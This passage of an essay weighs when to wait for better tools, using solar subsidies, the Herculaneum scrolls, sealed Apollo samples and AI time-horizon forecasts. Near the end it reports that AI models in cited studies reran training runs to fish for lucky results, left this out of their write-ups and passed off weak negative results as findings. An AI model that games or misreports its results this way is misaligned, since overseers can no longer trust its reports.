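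Much of the benefit of Germany's solar subsidies went abroad. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modeled competition among 15 panel manufacturers and estimated that, without any subsidies, people would have installed 78 percent less solar capacity between 2010 and 2015. German subsidies also gave manufacturers a reason to make panels more efficient, and 86 percent of the additional capacity from those improvements was outside Germany. German panel makers did less well because the subsidies attracted Chinese competitors with much lower costs, according to Clean Energy Wire.

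Germany deserves only part of the credit, though. In Gerarden's model, better efficiency explains only 3 to 32 percent of the fall in production costs. Most of the long decline also came earlier. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, say that solar electricity has become about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957 and was already 1,000 times cheaper by 2005. On a logarithmic scale, which suits proportional changes, three-quarters of the fall had happened by then.

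Baumgärtner and Farmer put China's share of the whole decline at 0.05 percent by dividing a fivefold fall by a 10,000-fold one. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about 17 percent. The late falls also mattered more than their share suggests, because they made solar power cheaper than the alternatives in sunny places.

### Why everyone would rather buy last

Under Wright's law, a buyer who waits saves money at the expense of other buyers. Suppose four countries each want one power plant of a new type, and the first plant costs $100 million. If the cost falls 20 percent each time the number of plants built doubles, the next three cost $80 million, $70 million and $64 million, for a total of $314 million regardless of who buys first. The country that was going to buy first can save $36 million by buying last, but the other three then each move up one place and together pay $36 million more.

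Each country therefore wants to go last, and if they all wait to do so, none gets a plant. If experience accounts for only half of the fall in price, as in the wartime records, the other countries lose about half of what the latecomer saves. Waiting then lowers the countries' combined cost, so buying early makes sense only if having the plant sooner is worth the difference.

The problem is worse when knowledge spreads easily, because a buyer or builder can learn from others without paying. *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* reports that American solar installers cut their costs far more through rivals' experience than through their own. Knowledge also crosses borders. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that when one country's costs for installing solar panels differ from the world average, most of the gap closes within about seven years.

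In practice, some people always have a reason to go first, because under the wait calculation anyone with a short job should start now. Someone with a three-month computation should buy a computer today, and that purchase helps pay for the faster machines that someone with a ten-year computation is waiting for. A field is more likely to stall when every use of a tool is long or expensive, as with starships.

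### Subsidies, prizes and public research

Governments can subsidize early buyers so that they don't lose by going first. The German case shows that much of the benefit can go to countries that paid nothing, which is why Gerarden argues for international coordination. The form of the subsidy matters too. *How cost-effective were subsidies for solar energy in Germany?* finds that German homeowners and landlords gave little weight to payments far in the future, so a guaranteed price over many years was an inefficient way to persuade them to install solar panels.

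A subsidy also fails to make a technology cheaper if the technology's costs don't fall with experience. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. They suspect that larger turbines are harder to install and that this cancels out what builders have learned. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before they pay for more of it. But that record can mislead because, as Clancy explains, it looks the same whether experience or something else lowered the cost.

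A prize sponsor pays only for success and doesn't have to choose the method, but must describe the result in advance. Competitors have to find their own funding until they win. A prize also tends to reward the last step. If CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction, had offered a large sum for accurate predictions, DeepMind would have won it, and the laboratories that had spent decades solving structures would have received nothing.

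Project Syndicate's *Germany's Sunshine Daydream* puts the cost of Germany's solar subsidies to Germans at about $130 billion. It argues that governments should instead fund research to make the technology cheaper first, and increase production later. *The Birth of a Power Source*, also in Project Syndicate, disagrees, arguing that Germans paid for the critical phase of cost reduction by providing a large market.

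The wartime records partly support both sides, since much of the fall in costs did not depend on experience with the product. The Human Genome Project also did well by paying for better methods before mass sequencing. But some lessons come only from production. Clancy describes a study of a car factory in its first year after a redesign, where workers noticed that two neighboring parts sometimes didn't fit together and traced the fault to a molded part whose shape varied. The factory fixed it by adjusting the plastic. A research laboratory could hardly have found that problem before the factory started making cars.

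Gerarden adds that if subsidies had not led manufacturers to innovate, governments might have done better to delay the subsidies until the innovations had arrived anyway.

### The whole body of work and one more project

A later tool can depend on a body of early work without depending much on any single project in it. People often cite this dependence to defend early work, but it can be a poor reason to start another project of the same kind. It helps to ask what the tool would have lacked without all of the early work, and then without the one project in question.

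The answers can be very different. Early programmers would have been worse off without the methods and error checks that human computers had developed, but another hundred digits of pi would have made no difference to them. AlphaFold needed the archive of protein structures, but probably not most of the structures in it. Claude's proof needed Mathlib far more than it needed the files from Buzzard's project.

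Each extra solar panel adds to manufacturers' experience, even if it is identical to the one before. This makes each later panel only very slightly cheaper, but there may be billions of them. In research, by contrast, a contribution that repeats earlier work may add nothing. One more structure of a common kind of protein does little to improve a prediction model, while a new structure of an antibody attached to its target could help much more, since there is little other data for predicting where antibodies bind.

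The value of one more project also depends on when it starts. When the protein archive opened in 1971, each new structure added a lot to what researchers knew. If laboratories had held back then because one structure would hardly matter to a tool fifty years away, there would have been no archive. The argument against one more project holds only once others have done enough, and people in the middle of the work may not be able to tell when that is. In 1999, nobody knew how much of the data that a prediction model would need was already in the archive.

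### Working on the tool instead of the task

A team that spends its waiting time improving the tool it needs usually gains very little for its own project. In Heller's 100-year example, the best starting date is 33 years away. Suppose a thousand equally good teams are already improving the tool, and the waiting team speeds up progress by 0.1 percent by joining them. After 33 years of work, it gets the tool about 12 days early.

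But others benefit too. If 10,000 projects are waiting for the same tool, they gain about 330 years in total. The real figure would be lower because extra teams often duplicate each other's work, but it would be higher for a neglected tool with many users, which is where this kind of work makes the most sense.

Even then, a field can't assign everyone to building the tool, because people learn what the tool has to do by working on the task, as Richardson did with his failed weather forecast. Mathlib's contributors did both kinds of work at once, since every theorem they formalized became part of the tool.

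The same reasoning can be used to argue for speeding up AI. If AI will soon do most research faster than people can, helping to build it seems to help every other project. That would follow if a better tool only saved time, but more capable AI also brings risks, and some research has to be done before it is built. For example, work on keeping powerful AI systems under human control is of little use if it is finished after the systems it is meant for.

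The faster AI progresses, the less of that research people can finish before AI reaches a given level, even if they use AI themselves. Suppose a team always has the newest tools and works faster in proportion. By the time its tools are *V* times as fast as today's, it has done *c* × (*V* − 1) years' worth of work at today's speed, where *c* is the waiting threshold. Doubling the pace of AI progress halves *c*, and so halves the work done by that point. For example, by the time its tools are ten times as fast, the team has done about 13 years' worth of work if speed doubles every year, but only about 6.5 if it doubles every six months.

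Someone who thinks the risks are small, or who cares most about diseases AI might help cure, may still want faster progress. The disagreement is mainly about how much work has to come first and what harm would follow if it were unfinished, neither of which the calculation can determine.

One more person is unlikely to change the pace of progress much. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on difficult science and mathematics tests has been falling five- to tenfold a year. A researcher who joins an AI company adds a little to an already huge effort, while the same person might be one of a few dozen working on a neglected safety problem.

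Researchers can also improve the tools for their own subject without working on AI in general. They can collect data that models lack, write definitions for Mathlib or build programs that check an AI system's results. This avoids most of the objection, but AI companies can still use good data and automatic checks to train more capable models.

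## Scrolls, samples and sites that can be used only once

Anyone could recalculate pi after Shanks's mistakes, but some early work uses up its material. A scholar who cuts open a burnt scroll, or an archaeologist who digs out a grave, may leave nothing for a later team with better tools. The wait calculation leaves out this loss because it includes only the time and labor that a team loses by starting too early.

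### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a museum owns a sealed scroll with 100 columns of text. If scholars open it today, they can read 20 columns but will destroy the rest. Within thirty years someone may invent a scanner that can read 90 columns without opening the scroll. If nobody does, the museum can still open it and read the same 20 columns.

If the museum doesn't mind the delay, it should wait however small the chance of a scanner, because it can't end up with fewer columns. It doesn't need to know how fast tools are improving. Usually, though, delay does matter. Suppose a column read in thirty years is worth half as much as one read today. If the chance of a scanner is *p*, waiting is worth as much as reading this many columns now:

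½ × (20 + 70*p*) = 10 + 35*p*

| Chance of a scanner | Value of opening now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 13.5 |
| 29% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 41.5 |

The museum should wait if it thinks the chance is above about 29 percent. A rough guess is enough unless it is close to that figure.

If scholars could read the first 20 columns without damaging the others, they should start today whatever the chance *p* of a scanner, and read the other 70 later if one appears. If they open the scroll destructively, they lose that later reading, which is worth 35*p* columns. At a 50 percent chance, that is 17.5 columns, almost as many as they gain by opening it. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

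### Opening the Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum, near Naples, and turned the scrolls in its library into something like charcoal. Excavators found them in the 1750s. The collection now has about 1,840 catalogued papyri, many only pieces of scrolls, according to *Investigating Herculaneum papyri* (2017).

Camillo Paderni, who looked after the royal museum nearby, cut scrolls in half, copied whatever he could read, and removed that layer to reach the next. This method destroyed hundreds of scrolls. Antonio Piaggio, a priest and former curator of manuscripts at the Vatican, then built a machine that slowly unrolled a scroll by pulling on silk threads attached to its edge. It still damaged the papyrus, but far less than cutting and scraping.

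Mechanically opening the scrolls recovered many works of Epicurean philosophy, including treatises on ethics, rhetoric and the gods by Philodemus, whom scholars had known mainly as a poet. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026) report in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* that none of the texts identified so far survives anywhere else.

Other scrolls yielded almost nothing. Conservators tried to open the Herculaneum papyrus PHerc. 1667 in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and again in the 1980s. The last attempt produced ten fragments of the outer layers, but the sheets overlapped and scholars could make out only a few isolated letters. Together, the attempts reduced the roll's diameter from 4.9 centimeters to 2 and its weight from 14 grams to about 6. Scholars then classified it as unreadable.

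### Reading scrolls without opening them

Researchers first scanned Herculaneum papyri with phase-contrast X-rays in December 2013, but they could not unroll a scroll by computer or read much text. The ink is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus under it, so the two look almost the same in X-rays.

In 2023 Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, helped found the Vesuvius Challenge, a public contest with cash prizes for reading the scrolls. By February 2024 contestants had read the first full passages from a closed scroll, more than 2,000 characters (CNN, 2024). In 2025 the contest awarded a prize for the first title read inside a closed scroll, Philodemus's *On Vices*, Book 1. A year later researchers presented 70 columns of that work, according to Marianas Variety's *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*.

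In June 2026 Angelotti and colleagues read everything that remained of PHerc. 1667, the roll that conservators had given up on. They scanned it at a resolution of 2.4 micrometers using a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. A neural network marked where the surface of the papyrus probably lay, and software traced and flattened that surface. People then spent about 25 hours correcting the tracing for each of the roll's 31 turns, or nearly 800 hours in all.

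A second network looked for ink in patches about 0.6 millimeters wide. Angelotti and colleagues kept the patches small so that the network would be unlikely to complete a word by guessing. Nine specialists in ancient papyri then transcribed the text.

The team recovered the lower parts of 22 columns from a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic. Its author and title are unknown, perhaps because the title was in the lost upper part of the roll. They also identified another closed scroll as Book 8 of Philodemus's *On Gods*. Until then, scholars had securely identified only the first book and did not know that the work had at least eight.

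A sharper scan also confirmed the contest's first long reading. Ink directly visible in the new scan matches the letters that contestants found with a neural network in 2023.

Some scrolls are still very hard to read. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) announced the first text from another scroll that November. By then, the contest had reviewed 25 submissions on that scroll. Tightly compressed layers and faint ink remain the main obstacles, and better scans should help with both. Scanning part of PHerc. 1667 at 1.1 micrometers made some illegible passages readable. Since scanning leaves a scroll closed, reading it now doesn't prevent anyone from reading it better later.

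### Did the damage help to build the tool?

The ink detector that read PHerc. 1667 did depend on earlier destruction. Angelotti and colleagues first trained it on fragments of three papyri, where earlier attempts to open them had exposed the writing. The ink on these fragments is clear in infrared photographs, so the researchers matched each photograph to an X-ray scan of the same fragment and trained the network to recognize ink in the scans. The network then found traces of ink in PHerc. 1667 before any training on that scroll. An expert selected its more convincing predictions as new training examples, and the team repeated this over five rounds.

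Even the remains of scrolls that people scraped apart have proved useful. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) measured the surface relief of 16 letters on three papyri. Two of the papyri are the last sheets of outer pieces that people cut off in the 1750s and later scraped away layer by layer. At a resolution of 0.34 micrometers, a network could find the ink from the relief alone, scoring 0.89 for overlap with the real ink, where 1 is a perfect match. At two micrometers, the score fell to about 0.5. The result gives researchers a target resolution for future scanners.

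Like AlphaFold, the ink detector learned from earlier work, but it needed only a few fragments for its first training. Paderni could have cut open a handful of scrolls instead of hundreds and still left enough fragments to train it. Researchers may also have eventually found training data elsewhere. In the scan where ink is directly visible, an expert could mark examples inside the closed scroll. *A model carbonized papyrus scroll opens a novel path to identifying readable* (Dopke, 2026) describes a scroll that a laboratory made from modern papyrus, burnt to charcoal and read with X-rays. Its ink contained lead, which is much easier to detect than carbon, so it is not yet a full substitute for the originals.

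The unopened material is worth far more than the extra training data people could have got by opening it. The collection has 659 inventory numbers for such material, including 179 scrolls that may be complete or nearly so. Angelotti and colleagues estimate that those 179 scrolls contain between 21,000 and 36,000 columns of text.

### NASA's sealed Moon samples

NASA deliberately kept some of its Moon samples sealed, unlike PHerc. 1667, which survived because people failed to open it. The Apollo missions brought back 2,196 samples between 1969 and 1972, and scientists have studied pieces of nearly all of them. Zeigler, Gross and colleagues report in *Curation Challenges Associated with the Apollo Next Generation Sample Analysis Program* that six remained unopened until NASA started a program to study them. These were four tubes of soil, a separate soil sample and a frozen piece of basalt.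 NASA had also kept portions of other samples frozen or in helium.

Two of the tubes were a connected pair. Eugene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt hammered them into a landslide deposit in December 1972, on the last mission, Apollo 17. They sealed the lower tube, 73001, under vacuum on the Moon and brought back the upper one, 73002, in an ordinary container. NASA opened 73002 in 2019 and 73001 on March 23, 2022.

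Before opening either tube, curators used X-ray computed tomography to see the rocks inside in three dimensions, a first for tubes of this kind. With 73001 they also had to save any gas that had escaped from the soil. A team from Washington University in St. Louis built equipment to collect it, and the European Space Agency led work on a tool that could pierce the container without letting gas out. NASA expected very little gas, but modern mass spectrometers, which identify substances by the mass of their molecules, are so sensitive that several laboratories could share it. Opening the tube in 1972 would have left no gas for these instruments to analyze.

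James Dottin of Brown University measured the sulfur isotopes, atoms of sulfur with different masses, in rock from the pair of tubes. Their proportions were very different from those on Earth, though he had expected the Moon's mantle to match the Earth's. Early versions of his method, secondary ion mass spectrometry, existed in 1972 but were much less precise, although Brown University's *With new analysis, Apollo samples brought to Earth in 1972 reveal exotic* (2025) says that the method didn't exist then. The measurement may not have needed an unopened tube, since solid rock keeps better than gas.

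NASA kept only six of its 2,196 samples in reserve. This did little to limit research in the 1970s, because scientists had plenty of other material to study.

### Leaving part of a site unexcavated

Archaeologists face the same choice whenever they dig, because excavation removes the layers that show how objects relate to each other. UNESCO's *Recommendation on International Principles Applicable to Archaeological Excavations* (1956) asks countries to consider leaving some sites of different periods partly or wholly untouched, so that later excavators can use better techniques. It also suggests leaving "witness" areas unexcavated on larger sites so that others can check the original excavators' account of the layers, which would be useful even if techniques never improved.

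In its *Charter for the Protection and Management of the Archaeological Heritage* (1990), ICOMOS, an international body of conservation specialists, says archaeologists should excavate unthreatened sites only in exceptional cases, and should then leave part of the site undisturbed. It prefers surveys and other methods that do no damage. But where construction, looting or natural decay threatens a site, it says archaeologists should excavate.

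### When waiting also destroys

That exception matters because waiting keeps a choice open only while the material lasts. If the museum's scroll would lose a fifth of its text over thirty years, the chance of a scanner would have to be above 43 percent, instead of 29, to justify waiting. Leaving a site for later archaeologists doesn't preserve it if a builder is going to clear it next year.

Careful storage doesn't remove the risk. Alex Meshik, who helped build the gas equipment for 73001, points out in GPS Daily's *WashU scientists help recover gases from Moon rock time capsule* that no vacuum seal is perfect. His team couldn't know beforehand how well the seals had held for fifty years, so they designed the equipment to cope with leaks. The first tests suggested that the inner seal was probably intact.

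Waiting also deprives people of results in the meantime. If everyone had left the Herculaneum scrolls closed, readers would have gone without Philodemus's philosophy for about 270 years. Suppose someone in the 1750s had to choose between getting 20 columns immediately and 90 columns 270 years later, and valued a column equally in every year that people could read it. Opening the scroll early would give more total value until about 2100, even if the later scanner were certain to arrive. Someone who cared more about people living sooner would have an even stronger reason to open it early.

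Nobody in the 1750s could have predicted the scanner, since Wilhelm Röntgen didn't discover X-rays until 1895, so it is hard to blame Piaggio for unrolling some scrolls with the best method he had. Paderni's mistake was to keep using a destructive method on hundreds of scrolls. The attempt on PHerc. 1667 in the 1980s is harder to defend, because hospitals already had X-ray scanners that could produce cross-sections of the body. These were far too coarse to read a scroll, but they made a harmless method much easier to imagine.

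People also forget how to do work that nobody practices. When NASA opened 73002, its curators had not opened a tube of this kind for more than 25 years. Zeigler and colleagues had to find and clean the old equipment, replace missing parts and update the procedures. They built a full-sized model of the work cabinet and practiced on substitute material first. To make thin slices of the core for microscopes, they had to rebuild the devices that soak it in resin and harden it. Keeping a sample for fifty years therefore also means maintaining the equipment and training people to use it, or paying to recover the equipment and skills later.

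## Estimating whether to wait for AI on a research project

Whether to postpone a research project done on a computer depends mainly on how much of people's time AI would save later. Such a project usually uses up only that time, whereas opening a scroll too early can destroy the scroll.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, applied the wait calculation to everyday projects in early 2024, after deciding that he could have put off two of his own. One was a game he had made with the board game designer Justin Gary to help teams come up with ideas, often a dozen or more good ones in an hour. They were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 came out. Mollick instead wrote instructions that took the model through similar steps, and it listed a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. The other was software for educational games, which he had spent years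 building with a team at Wharton. He found that prompts could now do much of what the software did.

He suggests that anyone planning a project ask roughly these questions:

1. How long will it realistically take?
2. How much better could AI get in that time?
3. How much time would the better AI save?
4. Will AI be able to do the whole job before the project ends, or change what the job is for?

The first three questions make up the ordinary wait calculation. The fourth needs a different calculation because it depends on what AI can do without help, not on how much it speeds up people's work.

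Mollick also warns that people who wait lose the chance to learn. He could get an AI to help him develop a teaching game only because he had spent years building such games himself. Waiting can become a habit of putting everything off, and AI progress may stall. He would not let the calculation keep him from anything he wanted to do.

His regret depends on hindsight, as does the idea that Buzzard should have waited. A team designing teaching games in the 2010s could not have foreseen GPT-4, and students learned from the games in the meantime.

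### Postponing the engineering

In January 2025 Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, decided not to work on any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. AI was making research code much quicker to write, but he saw it improving more slowly at coming up with ideas. He therefore advised other safety researchers to leave many projects as written plans until an AI agent could carry them out.

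He tried this reasoning on five papers he had helped to write in 2024.

| Subject of the paper | His verdict | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting part of a commercial language model | Well timed | Researchers should normally publish a security flaw at once |
| Open problems in language model safety | Well timed | Other researchers use it as a reference |
| A contest in attacking and defending language models | Too early | Most of the work was building the platform, and the models soon went out of date |
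| How language models refuse requests | Well timed | Other groups built on it |
| Checking AI forecasts for consistency | Too early | It took a lot of engineering, and good AI forecasters did not exist yet |

Paleka concludes that half the papers were mistimed, though he judged only two of the five that way. Conferences had accepted all five or seemed likely to, so a paper can succeed and still come too early. He thinks a quick 15-page version of the forecasting paper might have been better than the 56 pages his team wrote.

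Paleka acknowledges that the review leaves out what other researchers would have done. A rival group independently did much of the work in the first paper and published it a week later. If his team had waited, it would have lost the credit, but other researchers would still have had most of the result.

Paleka suggests, as a rough assumption, that coding time halves every year, which gives a waiting threshold of 17.3 months. The table shows an all-coding project that would take six months today.

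| Start | Labor (months) | Finish (months from now) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 6 |
| In one year | 3 | 15 |
| In two years | 1.5 | 25.5 |

Someone who wants the result soon should start now. Waiting two years saves 4.5 months of labor but delays the result by 19.5 months. The saving is smaller if AI speeds up only the coding. If three of the six months go into choosing the question, interpreting results and writing, the project will still take 3.75 months when started two years from now.

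The case for delay therefore depends on what researchers can do with the labor it frees. Paleka thinks that safety researchers often have too many ideas and too little time. Suppose one of them has two six-month projects. One is all coding, and the other, perhaps a set of interviews, would go no faster with AI. If the coding comes first, both are finished after twelve months. If the interviews come first, the coding starts after six months with better tools and takes 4.2 months, so both are finished after 10.2 months. The researcher saves nearly two months without sitting idle. Paleka's advice is a good rule for deciding which project to do first, but it gives someone with only one project little reason to wait.

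He would start at once on research that finds security flaws before attackers use them, helps with a problem people are already working on, or builds lasting skills. He would also study current AI systems when the results could influence an ongoing debate, and build demonstrations that draw other researchers into a new area. Because ideas take time to spread, he recommends the last two only to people with an existing reputation or a plan for reaching the right audience. Before starting any other large project, he would write down why it has to happen this year rather than in two years with a quarter of the engineering work.

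### Why a time horizon is not a speed

Paleka's yearly halving was only a guess. The best-known measurement of AI progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate it. They record how long experts take to do various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

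Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the speed of work, rather than the horizon, doubled every 3.6 months, the waiting threshold would be 5.2 months, and anyone with a longer project would do better to wait.

But a time horizon measures which tasks a model can complete, not how quickly it completes them. A model with a 27-hour horizon might need one hour for a task that takes a person 27 hours, and a later model with a 54-hour horizon might also need an hour for it. The horizon does help answer Mollick's fourth question, because it gives a rough date when AI could do a whole job alone.

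If the trend continues, the horizon in *t* months will be 27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours. A job that takes a person *L* hours therefore comes within reach after

*t* = 3.6 × log₂(*L*/27)

months. The table compares this with one person who starts now, works 2,000 hours a year and gets no help from AI. It assumes that the AI model finishes almost immediately once the job is within reach.

| Length of job (hours) | One person finishes (months from now) | AI can do it (months from now) |
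|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 3 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 22 |
| 4,400 | 26 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 31 |

Doubling the length of a job doubles the time a person needs to do it but adds only 3.6 months to the wait. Waiting gets the result sooner only for jobs longer than about 4,400 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work. For a 2,000-hour job, waiting delays the result by about ten months but saves a year of someone's labor.

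The person in this comparison would finish sooner by changing tools midway. If AI halves the time all of their work takes each year, the 2,000-hour job takes about nine months. At that rate, waiting leads to an earlier finish only if the job would take more than roughly 17,000 hours at today's speed, which is over eight years of work.

### How far to trust the date

A 50 percent chance of success is enough if someone can easily check the result and run the model again. If attempts failed independently, four of them would give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. In practice, a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. More attempts also don't help when nobody can recognize a correct answer.

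The estimate also treats the job as a single task for one model. Many agents can split a job, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem, where a computer checked every piece. A 2,000-hour job that can be split as neatly, into 74 pieces of 27 hours, might be within reach today. Without such checks, splitting it is risky, because even if agents got each piece right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 74 were right would be under half.

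The measured horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error of that size would move the date for a 2,000-hour job by about four months and put the break-even length between 3,500 and 5,300 hours.

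The bigger assumption is that the trend will last through six more doublings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. We don't know whether going from 200 hours to 2,000 will be harder or easier than those steps, because no model has had a horizon anywhere near that long.

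Forecasters have been wrong even about the next few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes her January 2026 prediction of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, which she soon decided was too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a new set of harder tasks, so the two are not directly comparable.

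The trend may also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a 2,000-hour job would come within reach in about 11 months, just before an unaided person could finish it. But horizons doubled less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so a doubling time of 3.6 months probably includes much of this acceleration already.

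Data from inside AI companies suggest a much later date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that general test scores would predict with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. For September 2026, the scores imply a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

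If AI's time horizon starts at 12 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months, AI would need four years to reach a 2,000-hour job, and waiting would produce an earlier result only for jobs longer than about 9,000 hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, and requiring 80 percent success shortens any horizon. Still, a researcher whose work resembles OpenAI's internal tasks more than METR's tests should not plan on 22 months.

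### Where AI still falls short in research

Most tasks behind METR's main trend have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

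In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave the agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

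The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

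Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written what they were reviewing. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so the first setup was probably not the main cause.

A clear numerical goal doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

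Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Someone who waits for AI to do a project therefore still has to budget time for checking its work. Newer models that had probably learned the human technique in training got better results but still didn't match it, so they had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

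Models do much better when someone else chooses the problem and experiments give quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight such problems in AI research. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The study had 24 human experts work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

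The measure in *TasteVal* is a speed, because each run had one chip and did one experiment at a time. For the best models it has doubled every three months since December 2025, which gives a waiting threshold of 4.3 months. If a project consisted only of experiments like these and would take longer than that, the team would finish sooner by waiting to start, unless they could change models midway. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months. A researcher who wants a better result, not just the same result sooner, should expect much less from a short wait.

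The differences between these studies may be partly due to the models, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any model that Kirgis and colleagues tested. But newer models still fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organization. Even so, Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, so a failure in 2026 is weak evidence that models will still fail in 2028.

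All this supports Paleka's distinction between engineering and ideas. A researcher can reasonably expect AI to take over most of the coding soon, but has much less basis for predicting when it will take over deciding what to study, noticing dead ends and judging whether a result is good enough.

### What people learn by starting

Doing research also makes people better at it. Paleka says his 2024 papers, including some he considers mistimed, made him a stronger researcher. If he had waited for AI to write them, he would have known less about which results to believe. That skill matters more when models exaggerate their results, because someone has to recognize when an experiment was rerun only to get a better number by chance.

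However, a year spent learning to write code that AI will soon write better is a poor use of time, and Paleka counts only skills that will stay valuable. If the purpose of a project is to learn, Mollick suggests making it more experimental and putting less weight on the finished product.

An early start can also show that a project isn't worth finishing. Suppose a 2,000-hour project has an even chance of being a dead end, and one month of preliminary work would show whether it is. A researcher who does that work now can drop a bad idea after a month. If the idea is good, the researcher can continue, or wait for AI with a much clearer plan. Someone who postpones everything until AI can do the whole job won't find out for 22 months. The preliminary work is a short job, so by the wait calculation it should start now.

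But AI will also reduce the labor that preliminary work takes. If METR's trend continues, in about nine months a model could do that month of work by itself. Doing it now gives the answer about eight months sooner, which is worth a month of labor if someone has to choose a thesis topic or apply for a grant during those eight months. If nobody would act on the answer in that time, the preliminary work can wait too.

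## Choosing which questions to leave to AI-assisted researchers

A researcher with two projects can save time by leaving the one with more coding until AI tools improve. A field can do the same with its questions, since it has far more questions than people and can choose the order in which to answer them. The questions it defers will go to later researchers with better AI assistance.

The wait calculation can't determine which questions to defer, because it assumes the job is fixed. Researchers often find out over time that a question doesn't matter, or that another matters more. An answer can also arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

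### What makes work worth more early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered this problem for work on preventing human extinction and comparable catastrophes. He expected such work to go on for decades, and described one effect that makes labor more valuable later and four that make it more valuable earlier.

Ord's reason for delay is nearsightedness, his term for the way people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. His example is a researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Anyone who started such a project in 2014 could not have known about the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

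Course setting means finding out whether a field is going in the right direction. Ord imagines a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people in more general skills. If it notices the mistake after one year instead of ten, it misdirects one year's recruits instead of ten years' worth.

Self-improvement is worth more early because people can use a new skill for longer. Few people, for example, would choose to take a university degree at the end of their career. Organizations benefit from fixing their inefficiencies early for the same reason.

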